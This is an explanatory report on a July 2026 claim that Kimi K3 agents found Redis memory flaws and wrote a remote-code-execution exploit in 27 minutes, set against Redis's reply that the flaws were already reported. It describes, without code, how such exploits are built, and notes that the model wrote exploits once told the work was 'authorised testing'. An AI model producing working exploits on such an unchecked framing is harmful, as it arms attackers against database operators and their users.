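# The July 2026 claim that Kimi K3 found and exploited a Redis zero-day in 27 minutes

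## Redis, Kimi K3 and the events of July 2026

Redis is a widely used database that keeps its data in memory, and a company of the same name maintains it. In July 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou said that agents running Kimi K3, a large language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had found a previously unknown flaw in Redis and written a working exploit for it in 27 minutes. Shou then said there were 19 unknown flaws. On 27 July Redis replied in Curtis Means's *Security update* (2026) that the published material showed three real flaws and that other researchers had already reported all three.

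Both sides agree that those three flaws were real but disagree on whether they were new. Redis had seen no evidence for the rest of the 19, and it took no position on how much the model did without human help.

### What Redis does

A conventional database keeps its records on disk, and a busy website may need the same few records thousands of times a second. Many sites therefore put Redis in front of the main database as a cache, which keeps often-needed data in memory so that it can be read without going to disk. The Stack, a technology news site, says Redis is also commonly used to hold login sessions, pass messages between programs, keep counters and leaderboards, and, increasingly, search data for AI applications. It describes Redis as still dominant in its niche despite competition from Valkey, a Linux Foundation project. An intruder who takes over a Redis server can reach whatever the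 application keeps there, which may include the session of every logged-in user.

A program that uses Redis stores each value under a name, called a key, and uses that name to retrieve it. Red Hat, which ships Redis with its version of Linux, notes in *RHSA-2026:25219* (2026) that keys can hold lists, sets and other structures as well as plain text. Some of the more specialised structures are relevant to the July 2026 claim. A stream is a running log of messages that several programs can divide among themselves. RedisBloom, a module bundled with Redis 8, adds structures that give up some exactness to save memory. TDigest estimates percentiles, such as the loading time that 99 per cent of page visits stay under, and TopK tracks the most frequent items in a flow of data.

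Redis can also save a value in a compact form, for a backup or a move to another server. The RESTORE command rebuilds the value from that form. All three flaws described in Redis's statement arise when Redis loads saved data. Loading code is prone to such flaws because it must correctly lay out in memory data that may come from anywhere.

### Why a memory error can hand over the machine

Redis is written mostly in C, which is fast partly because it leaves memory management to the programmer. A program requests a block of memory of a certain size, uses it, and then frees it. The language doesn't check that the program stays inside the block or stops using it after freeing it.

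In C, a use-after-free occurs when a program keeps using memory that it has already released and that may now hold something else. A double free occurs when the program releases the same memory twice, which can cause memory still in use to be given out again. An out-of-bounds write occurs when the program writes outside the block of memory it was allotted. These labels overlap in practice. Redis calls the Streams flaw a use-after-free, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-66373* (2026) classifies it as a double free.

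Most such mistakes scramble some data and crash the program. But memory also holds information that determines what the program does next, so an attacker who controls what is written to the wrong place can sometimes make the program run the attacker's commands. Doing this to another machine over a network is called remote code execution. The attacker then has whatever access Redis had.

Redis had met this kind of problem before. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers, described one in *Redis Stack RedisBloom Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). RedisBloom failed to check user-supplied data, and an attacker who could log in could use the error to run code. Redis received the report on 18 July 2024, and the public advisory came out almost six months later, on 9 January 2025. Such a delay is normal in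 private reporting, and it matters in deciding what counts as an unknown flaw.

### From a flaw to an attack

Of the two famous numbers in this case, 19 is the count of flaws found, and 27 minutes refers to a run that ended in one working exploit. IBTimes UK's *Kimi K3 Beat Claude at Coding, Now It's Allegedly Writing Zero-Day Exploits* presented discovery and exploitation as a single process in which a model went from source code to finished attack code. Shou described it the same way, but finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps that differ greatly in difficulty.

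Finding a flaw means identifying a place where the code mishandles some input. A researcher can do this by reading the source or by fuzzing, which is feeding the program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for odd behaviour. The result may be only a suspicion at this point, because a check elsewhere in the program may catch the bad input before it does harm, in which case there is no flaw to report.

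If a researcher can crash the program on demand with a particular input, that removes much of the doubt about whether the error is real. Such an error is already a nuisance to anyone whose website depends on the server, but whether it can do worse harm can remain unclear for a long time, even after the maintainers have fixed it. When Redis fixed a miscalculated buffer size in August 2026, Fame Systems' *Redis Closes Multiple Vulnerabilities Enabling Code Execution and Data Leaks* (2026) noted that the developers had not explained whether the flaw could only cause a crash or could also let an attacker run code.

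Building a working exploit is usually much harder than causing a crash, because modern operating systems have defences meant to ensure that a memory error ends in a crash and nothing else. Researchers who test AI models treat it as a separate skill. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model known flaws and measures how far it gets in exploiting them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of building complete exploits "given a vulnerability", and according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its top level is running code of the attacker's choice. A model could be good at building exploits and still be poor at finding flaws, or the other way round.

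Shou published proof-of-concept code to show that the flaws could be exploited, and its documentation described the work as authorised and non-destructive. To attack a real victim, someone would need a way to reach a server running an affected version, and a login unless the server had no password. The account would also need permission to use RESTORE. As of 24 July, The Hacker News (2026) had found no reports of real-world attacks in Redis's release notes or the researchers' repositories.

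### Zero-days, duplicates and CVE numbers

In everyday security talk, a zero-day is any flaw without a released fix, whoever knows about it. In the stricter sense, the maintainer must also be unaware of the flaw. A flaw that has been reported but not yet fixed is therefore a zero-day only in the loose sense. Repairs can take months, as in the RedisBloom case of 2024, and someone else may independently find the flaw during that time. Users still cannot patch it, but the maintainer already knows about it.

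Maintainers call such a second finding a duplicate. The term is common in bug bounty programmes, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws privately and pays for the reports it accepts. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so "duplicate" refers to the order in which reports arrived. It does not imply that the second finder copied the first or had the chance to, since the earlier report is normally secret until a fix comes out.

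A CVE number is a public catalogue number that lets people be sure they mean the same vulnerability, but it is a poor guide to when anyone found the flaw. For example, the official record for the Streams flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-66373* (2026), was reserved and published within the same second, shortly after midnight UTC on 25 July, two days after Redis had shipped fixes. CVE numbers are also an unreliable way to count flaws, because many flaws never get one or get one late. In its release notes for version 8.10.1, Redis (2026) listed several security fixes but gave a CVE number for only one.

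### Kimi K3 and its agents

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), put the model's size at 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model uses only a fraction of them at a time, because much of its network is divided into 896 "experts" and it picks 16 for each token, or piece of text, that it processes. arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, puts the number of active parameters at 104 billion, about twice an estimate that circulated at the launch. K3 can take in up to a million tokens at once, which is useful for reading a large program.

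At the time, Kimi K3 was the strongest model with downloadable weights. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model scored 57 on a general index of model ability from the firm Artificial Analysis. The next-best model with downloadable weights scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

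Anyone who has a model's weights, or parameters, can run it on their own machines, beyond the developer's control. For its first eleven days, K3 was available only as a service, through Moonshot's website, apps and programming interface. Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Shou's posts came out before that date, so the runs they describe must have used a hosted version. Even after the release, the model was not easy to run. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives the size of the files as 1.5 terabytes.

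A language model by itself only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. It can open a source code file, compile a program, run a test and, if the test fails, try something else, all without a person typing any commands.

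Shou said that 32 agents took part in the 27-minute run. Each agent is a separate session with the same model, with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done so far. A data centre can run many sessions at once. One agent coordinates the others by splitting the job into parts, writing their instructions and collecting their results. For example, one agent might read the code for streams while another tests a module.

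Moonshot had been building its models to work this way for some time. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, K3's predecessor, K2.5, could direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 tool calls without a person dividing up the work in advance. The company also described K3 using more than 20 sub-agents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. The figure of 32 is therefore plausible.

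The arrangement affects how to read a time like 27 minutes, because this is elapsed time, during which agents can do a great deal of work in parallel. But adding agents doesn't speed up a job proportionally. Moonshot claimed that its swarm of up to 100 agents finished a job at most 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, agents can't start writing an exploit until they have found a flaw.

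### The order of events

- 5 May 2026: Redis published an advisory on five flaws along with fixed versions, a copy of which is at The Mail Archive. In its notes for version 8.8, Redis (2026) warned that each of the five might lead to remote code execution. Version 8.8.0 came out the same month.
- 16 July: Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service.
- Week of 20 July: Shou posted the claims about Kimi K3 on X. Working exploit code was public by the 23rd.
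- 23 July: Redis shipped seven security releases, one for each branch of the software it was maintaining: 6.2.23, 7.2.15, 7.4.10, 8.2.8, 8.4.5, 8.6.5 and 8.8.1. Between them they fixed the Streams flaw and the TDigest flaw.
- 25 July: MITRE published the CVE record for the Streams flaw. The description, which Red Hat's *Bug 2506985 (CVE-2026-66373)* (2026) reproduces, traces it to an incomplete fix for one of the five flaws from May.
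- 27 July: Redis published its statement on the Kimi K3 claims and said that an open-source fix for the TopK flaw was still to come. Moonshot released K3's weights the same day.
- 17 August: Redis released version 8.10.1 and updates for seven older branches. The notes for 8.10.1 include a memory fix in TopK, very probably the one promised in July. Fame Systems presented the August updates as a response to Shou's findings, although Redis had already said that it knew of the TopK flaw from someone else.

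## The researchers' case: the model did it almost alone

Shou made the case in a few short posts on X. In the first, which IBTimes UK quotes, Shou wrote that Kimi K3 had "exploited the latest Redis server with a 0day it discovered" and that all it took was "27min with 32 agents". In a follow-up, Shou called K3 "the first llm that is capable and willing to write an exploit". Shou later wrote that the same workflow had found "19 0days in latest Redis 8.8.0 in 1.5hrs".

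In its strongest form, the claim is that a person chose a target and a goal and the model did nearly everything else. The word "latest" strengthens the claim because version 8.8.0 was the newest release when Shou posted, and Redis had not yet released a fix for the flaw that the agents could have studied for clues.

The claim that K3 was "willing" is well supported. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not block exploit development and that the model helped without pushback, according to The Decoder. *Open Model Offensive Cyber*, a Chaos Labs commentary on the episode, says Shou needed only to tell the model that this was an authorised security test. Whether K3 was the "first" model both capable and willing is harder to judge. The leading American models were better than K3 at writing exploits in the government tests, but the testers had switched off those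 models' safeguards. Shou's claim requires both capability and willingness, so a model that can write an exploit but normally refuses to is not a counterexample.

### Shou and Bera Buddies

Shou's background is in fuzzing. Researchr's *Chaofan Shou*, a profile in a database of academic conferences, lists papers on fuzzing smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and browsers' security policies. According to IQ.wiki's *Chaofan Shou*, Shou dropped out of a doctorate at Berkeley, co-founded the blockchain security company Fuzzland, and joined the blockchain company Solayer as an engineer after it bought Fuzzland. The same profile lists about $1.9 million in bug bounty earnings from 2020 to 2022, some of it in locked tokens.

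In March 2026 Shou spotted that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In July Shou claimed that K3 had exploited Telegram as well as Redis, running a command in Telegram's desktop and iOS apps without the user clicking anything. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported the claim in *Китайська ШІ-модель Kimi K3 знайшла спосіб атакувати Telegram без кліків користувача* (2026), and Telegram had not confirmed it when the article came out on 23 July.

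Much less is public about Bera Buddies, the group that The Hacker News connects with the Redis disclosure. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Bera Buddies describes its business as "AI Agent Research" and names no members. As of April 2026, its main project there was AgentFlow, a program for running large numbers of agents at once. The installation command in AgentFlow's documentation fetches the program from Shou's personal account, and Shou is listed second among the seven authors on the AgentFlow paper. This suggests that Shou and the group share at least a tool and probably people.

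That paper, by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), is the best reason to take the Redis claim seriously before looking at any Redis code. It concerns the "harness", everything around a model that lets it work as a team of agents: their roles, instructions and tools, and who passes results to whom. AgentFlow tries out harnesses automatically. It runs the agents against a target program, uses signals from the running program to work out which part of the harness caused a failure, and rewrites that part. With Kimi K2.5, the system found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. Two of them, both with CVE numbers, were critical and let an attacker out of the sandbox, the confined space in which Chrome runs web pages.

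A team that had already found serious flaws in Chrome with an older Kimi model could plausibly find some in Redis with a newer one. The Chrome findings also cast doubt on Chaos Labs' claim that the Redis work was the first time a model behind the frontier had found zero-days in important current software.

But the Chrome result casts some doubt on the idea that the model worked almost alone. The paper's main claim is that the harness matters a great deal, and people with years of experience in finding flaws designed the system that built the harness. Crediting K3 with the Redis exploits therefore requires knowing what kind of harness it had.

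### What the agents did and what the person did

IBTimes UK gives the fullest account of the workflow. The agents downloaded the Redis source code, wrote fuzzers for it, and instrumented the program by adding code that reports what it is doing as it runs. When a test made Redis crash, agents examined the crash in a debugger, a tool for stopping a program and looking at its state. They then wrote a demonstration that an attacker with a login could run commands on the server.

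A human specialist would work in much the same way. The approach suits agents because they can check their progress without asking anyone, by seeing whether a test input crashes the Redis server or a demonstration exploit runs a command. A person could plausibly start such a job and leave it alone, which would be much harder with a legal brief, because somebody has to read it to judge its quality.

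Shou also published the prompt. In it, Shou told K3 to "use up to 64 subagents" to investigate Redis, write supporting tests, use a debugger and produce an exploit, and described the work as "authorized testing". IBTimes UK's account of the prompt mentions no particular flaw to look for and no part of the code to start in. If that was all the help K3 had, the human contribution was small. Shou picked the target, capped the number of agents, named some standard methods and specified the end product. Any competent model would know those methods, so naming them probably didn't help much.

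The prompt is also a clue about the harness. Chaos Labs describes Agent Swarm, Moonshot's own feature for coordinating sub-agents, as part of the set-up. An instruction to use "up to" 64 sub-agents makes most sense if the model was dividing up the work itself. The reported total of 32 would then be K3's own choice. With AgentFlow, by contrast, someone lays out the stages in advance as a graph of which agent feeds which. Its documentation gives an example with 94 steps, in which one agent plans, 64 work in parallel, and the rest merge and review their output. A coding agent can write the graph, but it is still written before the work starts. If Shou ran the Redis job through something like that, more of the credit belongs to whoever designed the pipeline.

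The prompt doesn't show, though, whether Shou later stepped in with corrections or how many earlier attempts failed. The Hacker News treats the degree of autonomy, the count and the times as self-reported. Redis's release notes for version 8.6.4 indicated that a relevant fix was in place when it was not, and Chaos Labs points out that public records do not establish whether K3 noticed that mismatch or found the flaw some other way. Comparing release notes with code is a good way to find flaws, but it is a different skill from finding them in the code alone.

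### Two runs or one

News accounts disagree about how the 27 minutes relate to the 90 minutes. The Stack reports that the agents found 19 flaws in 90 minutes, then turned one into an exploit in 27. The Hacker News attributes the exploit to "another run". Chaos Labs says everything took less than two hours, which fits the total of 27 and 90 minutes.

Shou's wording suggests two separate runs. In the first post, Shou says K3 exploited Redis with a flaw "it discovered" and gives 27 minutes as the total time for finding and exploiting it. Shou mentions the 19 flaws only in a later post, as a further result of the same workflow. If the agents had picked one flaw from a list of 19, it would have been natural to announce the list first. But this is an inference from a few words, and the runs may not have happened in the same order as the posts.

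On The Stack's reading, the agents already knew of a flaw when the 27 minutes began, so the figure covers only writing the exploit. On the reading that the posts support, it covers the whole path from source code to working attack, a more impressive claim that needs more evidence. Either way, the figure applies only to the exploit for 8.8.0. Shou's quoted posts give no time for the exploits against older versions.

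### What the researchers published

The repository held demonstration code for Redis 6.2.22, 7.4.9, 8.6.4 and 8.8.0, along with supporting files and testing notes. The code for the first three versions uses the Streams flaw, and the code for 8.8.0 uses the TDigest flaw. By 24 July, a day after Redis shipped its fixes, the researchers also claimed to have broken the patched version, 8.8.1. The Japanese technology site @IT later described code in the published material that uses the TopK flaw against both 8.8.0 and 8.8.1 (@IT's *RedisのRCE脆弱性、PoC公開で危険度増す 修正済み脆弱性の“抜け穴”が判明* (2026)). Redis partly supported the researchers' claim on 27 July, when it acknowledged that it had not yet released its open-source fix for TopK.

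The researchers did not publish a list of the 19 flaws, as Means noted. Withholding such details is reasonable while no fix is out, because they would help attackers. The lack of session logs for the exploits that the group did release is harder to explain. Software that runs agents can record each command and the time of each reply, and such a log would largely settle how fast K3 worked and how often a person stepped in. Neither IBTimes UK nor @IT lists such a log among the published files.

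### How often the exploits worked

The researchers published results from repeated trials of their code, which succeeded every time. @IT takes these results as a sign of very high reproducibility, but some of the samples are too small to support that conclusion.

If an exploit works with probability *p* on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. An exploit that works 55 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times out of five. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a perfect score in five attempts therefore rules out only true success rates below about 55 per cent. For a perfect score in *n* attempts, this lower limit is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*.

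| Redis version | Flaw used | Successful runs | Lowest true rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2.22 | Streams | 10 of 10 | about 74% |
| 7.4.9 | Streams | 5 of 5 | about 55% |
| 8.6.4 | Streams | 25 of 25 | about 89% |
| 8.8.0 | TDigest | 5 of 5 | about 55% |

The exploit for 8.8.0, behind the 27-minute claim, has one of the two weakest results. Its true success rate may well be close to 100 per cent, but five successes in five trials are also consistent with a rate of 60 per cent. Raising the lower bound to 95 per cent would take 59 successes in a row. Combining the four rows into 45 out of 45 doesn't help, because each row tests different code against a different version.

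The trials also took place in favourable conditions. For 8.8.0, the researchers started each run in a fresh container, a clean and isolated copy of the software, and their notes recommend a new server for all the demonstrations. Chaos Labs likewise describes the 8.8.0 exploit as tailored to a fresh server. The success rate could be a good deal lower against a database that has been handling traffic for months.

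None of this casts much doubt on whether the exploits work, since one honest success is enough to show that. Redis accepted that the underlying flaws were real, and The Hacker News mentions a separate proof of concept that used the same flaw to run commands on Redis 8.8.0. Chaos Labs noted, however, that nobody had yet independently reproduced the results.

The trials test only the finished code, so they can't confirm or refute the claim that made the story famous. The 8.6.4 exploit would score 25 out of 25 whether K3 wrote it in one go, the agents failed for a week first, or Shou repaired the last few lines by hand.

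## Redis's case: three real flaws, already reported by others

Redis said nothing in public about Kimi K3 for the first few days. When IBTimes UK ran its article on 23 July, Redis had not confirmed the flaws or published an advisory about Shou's findings in version 8.8.0, and neither Redis nor Moonshot AI had answered the site's requests for comment. The Stack asked Redis whether the research had prompted its patches, whether anyone had reported the flaws privately beforehand, and whether the newly patched 8.8.1 was still vulnerable. Redis did not immediately reply. The 23rd was a Thursday, so two days of the four-day wait fell on a weekend.

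This is why early articles call the findings unconfirmed. IBTimes UK left open whether Shou had found new flaws, variants of old ones, or something the maintainers would not count as a flaw. Those articles were out of date by the following Monday.

Redis shipped fixes on the 23rd, and its release notes described two of the flaws. A copy of one of the notes, NewReleases' *github redis/redis 8.2.8*, lists a use-after-free in loading stream data and out-of-bounds writes in RedisBloom and TDigest. Redis warned that either could lead to remote code execution, but neither entry names a finder or mentions AI. The Hacker News' *Kimi K3 Agents Found Redis Zero-Days and Built RCE Exploit, Researchers Say* (2026) noted a day later that the release notes confirmed the flaws but not the rest of Shou's account.

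The CVE record for the Streams flaw also appeared during the silence. MITRE assigned the number itself, so the record isn't confirmation by Redis.

### Three mistakes in loading saved data

Redis first responded publicly on Monday 27 July, in a short post by Means. Its staff had reviewed the researchers' published technical material and concluded that it demonstrated "three distinct issues".

The Streams flaw involves messages that a program has received but not yet confirmed as processed. Redis keeps a record of each one, which should belong to a single recipient, called a consumer. Corrupt saved data can make two consumers share a record, and Redis can then free the record's memory twice, once for each consumer.

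In the TDigest flaw, Redis loaded saved data without checking that the capacity stated in the data matched the memory it had set aside. When the stated capacity was larger, Redis could write past the end of that memory. The July fix requires the two sizes to match, according to The Hacker News.

Redis said least about the TopK flaw, which it called a "wild-free". Damaged saved data leads the program to free memory it should not. @IT also describes it as an improper release of memory. Redis had good reason to be brief, since its open-source users did not yet have a fix.

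INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25589* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar flaw from May, in which the RedisBloom module did not properly check saved values before rebuilding them. In late October, Redis was still tightening the code that loads four kinds of RedisBloom structure, including TopK and TDigest, because it did not consistently reject invalid sizes and counts. Releasebot's *Redis Open Source Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists that change under ordinary bug fixes, without mentioning Kimi K3. Repeated errors of the same kind make this part of the program an obvious place to search, so it is more likely that several people would find the same flaw there.

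The record for the Streams flaw lists a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. The score is high even though an attacker needs a login and the attack is hard to carry out, because a successful attacker could read the data, change it and take the server down. However, MITRE calls it an "unusual case" for an attacker to have permission to use RESTORE.

*Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) explains why a flaw can matter even if the attacker needs a login. It was written by the maintainers of Valkey, which began in March 2024 as a fork (a separately developed copy) of Redis. They point out that someone who can run commands in the database can usually delete or change data already, so a bug that only lets that person crash the server adds little. Valkey has therefore stopped issuing advisories for such crashes. It still issues them for memory errors with a credible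 path to running code, because those can give an attacker powers that a login does not. By that standard, at least the Streams and TDigest flaws would have merited an advisory, since Redis itself warned of remote code execution.

### The earlier reports

Redis's main claim is that all three flaws had already been reported through its bug bounty programme. Means wrote that the people who reported them "do not appear to be affiliated" with the researchers behind the posts. The caution is sensible, since Redis could compare names and accounts but could not rule out a connection it didn't know about.

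Redis named none of the earlier reporters and did not say whether one person had found all three flaws or several people had found one each. It also gave no dates, though it could have done so without identifying anyone. The missing dates matter more, because "already reported" could mean the day before Shou's first post or six months before it. If the reports were only days old, two groups had found the same flaws at nearly the same time, and Redis had barely had time to respond. If they were months old, Redis had left known flaws unfixed in software that it still maintained.

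Redis had an obvious motive to play down the episode, since already knowing about the flaws looks better than being surprised by a chatbot. But it was also admitting that it had known about the flaws and that many of its users still had no fix when strangers published working exploits. Thanking the researchers and pointing to how quickly it had responded would have been more flattering. Inventing earlier reports would also have been risky, because the staff who run the bounty programme would have known that they did not exist.

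Redis's May release notes for version 8.8 give some support to its account of the Streams flaw. They list a fix for a double free in loading streams, which is probably the same flaw. If so, someone had noticed it well before Kimi K3 came out. For the TDigest and TopK flaws, the claim that others had already reported them is based only on Redis's statement.

In July, Redis patched seven branches within days of the posts, but that speed is weak evidence that it already knew of the flaws, because it could have moved just as fast without any warning. Olson and colleagues wrote in September that Valkey, which relies on a handful of maintainers, could now release a fix for a zero-day on the day it learned of the flaw. They credited AI tools that help carry a fix over to older versions.

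Redis also said that it had received no report from Shou's group and had learned of the research from the posts on X. The researchers described the work as "authorised" in their documentation, but that therefore can't mean Redis had agreed to this particular project. The lack of contact also helps explain why the two sides disagreed about whether the flaws were new. Shou could have called them zero-days in good faith, not knowing that others had reported them. If the group had submitted its findings first, Redis could have pointed out the earlier reports.

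Redis did not rule out the other claimed flaws. It had not seen a complete list of them or any supporting technical details, and it offered to review anything further that became available.

### What Redis conceded and what it left open

Redis's statement answered most of The Stack's questions. Redis had already known about the flaws privately, but the public posts still affected the timing of the patches. The company said it had "expedited" the open-source fixes for the Streams and TDigest flaws. Rushing out fixes for seven branches suggests that it didn't consider the flaws trivial.

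Redis said it had already fixed the TopK flaw in its commercial products, Redis Software and Redis Cloud, and had nearly finished fixing it in other managed versions, which a provider runs for the customer. Users of the free open-source version had to wait for a fix, so 8.8.1 was still vulnerable, though Redis didn't say so outright.

Redis's statement was also less specific about the danger than its release notes four days earlier, which had warned of remote code execution. The statement did not use that phrase or say whether Redis staff had run the published exploits. Redis accepted that the material demonstrated three flaws, without confirming that every exploit worked as claimed.

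Redis said it already knew about the three flaws. This undercuts the word "0day" in Shou's posts, at least in its strict sense, but not the claim that Kimi K3 found a flaw and exploited it in 27 minutes. Redis did not dispute that figure or the number of agents, and it said nothing about how much help the model had. It could not judge these things from the outside, because bounty records can show who first told Redis about a flaw but not how someone else found it.

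Redis's statement gives no indication that anyone leaked the earlier reports to Shou's group. Public code is a more plausible source of hints, particularly for the Streams flaw, because version 8.8.0 already contained a fix.

Researchers now also often find the same flaw independently. In one two-week period in 2026, three researchers unaware of each other reported the same use-after-free to Valkey, according to Olson and colleagues. The bug was in the script debugger, which few people use, so the feature's popularity doesn't explain the coincidence. They add that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of the network software HAProxy have also seen duplicate reports, and they attribute the increase to AI models that make code easier to search. Valkey published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, nearly four times the earlier monthly rate.

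The Valkey case makes it quite believable that Kimi K3 found the Redis flaws without help from the earlier reports. It also makes the discovery less remarkable, because a flaw that several people find within a short time was probably not very hard to find. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the exploit, because Redis did not say whether any of the earlier reporters had also built a working one.

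Redis also didn't say whether the earlier reporters had used AI. They may well have, since The Hacker News notes that AI had already found another remote code execution flaw in Redis, which the company patched in May. If so, Kimi K3 may not have been the first model to find these three flaws.

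## Whether the flaws were unknown

Redis said it already knew about the three flaws but gave no dates for the earlier reports, so readers couldn't check the claim from its statement alone. Dated release notes, vulnerability records and source code largely support the claim for the Streams flaw, but the support is weaker for the TDigest and TopK flaws.

### The May advisory and a fix that fell short

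The public history of the Streams flaw begins on 5 May 2026, when Redis's *Security advisory* (Lakhani, 2026) announced five flaws that might each let a logged-in attacker run code. Three of them involved RESTORE, the command that all the July exploits needed. One was in Redis itself (CVE-2026-25243), one in its time series module and one in RedisBloom (CVE-2026-25589). The other two were use-after-frees elsewhere in the program. Redis had therefore publicly disclosed serious memory errors in its code for loading saved data ten weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

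The advisory also credited the finders by name, which Redis did not do in July. Some of them had found their flaws at ZeroDay.Cloud, a hacking competition hosted by the security company Wiz. CVE-2026-25243 covers two separate discoveries. Emil Lerner found a double free, and Joseph Surin found errors in a feature called vector sets.

MITRE says in its record that the Streams flaw exists "because of an incomplete fix for CVE-2026-25243". An incomplete fix typically blocks the reported input, but some other input can still cause the same kind of damage. The Streams flaw is also a double free, so the incomplete fix was most likely the one for Lerner's discovery.

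Redis had already dealt with the problem in its newest version by the time Shou posted. The Hacker News reviewed the source code and found that version 8.8.0, released in May, contained a check that stops two consumers from sharing one record. Version 8.6.4 lacked the check, even though its release notes cited the code change that added it. The 8.6 branch got the check only on 23 July, with 8.6.5. Two other versions that the researchers attacked, 6.2.22 and 7.4.9, also lacked it, and Redis had told people to install those updates in May.

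Someone at Redis, or an outside contributor, had therefore noticed the mistake and written a correct check by May. But Redis may not have known that the check was missing from older versions. The notes for 8.6.4 read as if the staff believed they had copied it over.

Redis may also have underestimated the problem. Its notes for the first release candidate of 8.8 list two fixes for stream loading under ordinary bug fixes, well below the security fixes. One of them fixes a double free and looks like a match for the Streams flaw, but its number differs from that of the change The Hacker News identified, so the match is less certain than the wording suggests. If Redis did classify the check as a routine fix, its developers would have had less reason to make sure it reached every older branch.

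### Why a gap between versions helps

Redis maintains several branches because many users stay on an old version for years to avoid changes that might break their applications. When developers add a safety check to the newest branch, they also reveal that the code was wrong without it. Anyone can see the new check by comparing versions, and an older branch without it is an obvious place to look for the same flaw.

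Comparing the code before and after a published fix removes much of the work of finding a flaw. Redis is a large program, and a researcher starting from nothing has to decide which parts to examine. A published fix shows where to look and often what the mistake was. Security researchers call a flaw with a public fix an "n-day" and generally consider finding one less impressive than finding a flaw that nobody has noticed. Comparing the two versions also suits AI agents well, since it mostly takes patient reading.

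Valkey and Redis still share a good deal of code, so a fix in one can also point to a mistake in the other. On 21 July, Valkey fixed a use-after-free in its handling of encrypted (TLS) connections, which Debian's *CVE-2026-56684* traces to the processing of pending data. Redis's *Security Advisory* (Lakhani, 2026) described what looks like the same flaw 38 days later, a use-after-free in "TLS pending-data processing". Redis may have shipped its fix before it published the advisory, but until the fix shipped, Valkey's code showed where to look for the flaw in Redis.

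Attackers exploit flaws that already have a fix. On 19 October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security updated its *Redis security advisory (AV26-423)* (2026) to note public reports that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-25243. The notice doesn't specify which of the bugs under that number they used or mention the Streams flaw.

### The report to Valkey

The best evidence from outside Redis also comes from Valkey, which had inherited the Streams flaw. In its 21 July notes for version 8.1.9, Valkey (2026) listed a fix for corrupt stream data in which consumers share a record, and warned that the flaw could allow remote code execution. Redis released its own patches two days later. Valkey credited the report to two people with the handles z0v3r1n and lifip.

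Valkey's flaw has its own CVE number, CVE-2026-63639. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63639* (2026) gives a description that closely matches the Streams flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-63639* (2026) links the number to the same code change as the release notes. GitHub, which issues CVE numbers for projects it hosts, reserved this one on 17 July and published the record on 18 August.

The reservation means that somebody must have told Valkey about the Streams flaw by Friday 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the week before Shou's posts. Two people could in principle have found the flaw with the model on its first day, reported it and persuaded the maintainers that it was serious, but that would have been very fast.

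The numbering of Valkey's code changes suggests an even earlier date. GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed changes in a single sequence, in the order people open them. The Streams fix has a number 161 lower than the encrypted-connection fix in the same release, so developers probably opened it weeks earlier.

This strongly supports Redis's position that people had found the Streams flaw before Shou announced anything, but it doesn't prove that they had told Redis. Someone who finds a mistake in shared code has good reason to report it to both projects, especially when one of them pays bounties, but Redis has not said whether z0v3r1n and lifip were among its reporters. Bera Buddies names no members, so the handles alone can't rule out a link to Shou's group, though there is no evidence of one.

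The two reporters may have started by noticing that Valkey lacked the check that Redis 8.8.0 had contained since May. If so, they too had found an n-day, but in a related project.

### TDigest: the flaw behind the 27 minutes

The TDigest flaw matters more to Shou's claim because the 27-minute exploit used it. Redis had not released an open-source fix when Shou posted. It did so on 23 July, in version 8.8.1 and three older branches.

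The separate proof of concept for the same flaw was also public by 24 July, but The Hacker News doesn't say who wrote it or exactly when it appeared. If it came out before Shou published, the flaw was already circulating. If it came out on the 23rd or 24th, it could have been based on Redis's fix or Shou's code, so it wouldn't show who knew of the flaw earlier.

The notes for Redis Software 7.8.6-286, a version of Redis's commercial product, provide a better clue. In them, Redis (2026) lists missing validation when loading `td_histogram_t`, the code's name for a TDigest structure, and warns that this could make the program write past the end of its memory. That is very close to the description of the July flaw. The page was last updated on 8 July, eight days before Kimi K3 came out, according to Redis's documentation data (Redis, 2026).

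If this entry refers to the same flaw, it nearly proves Redis's case. It would also mean that Redis had protected its paying customers before its open-source users, as it later acknowledged doing with TopK. But the same loading code could have lacked more than one check, and Redis may have fixed a different flaw from the one the July exploit used.

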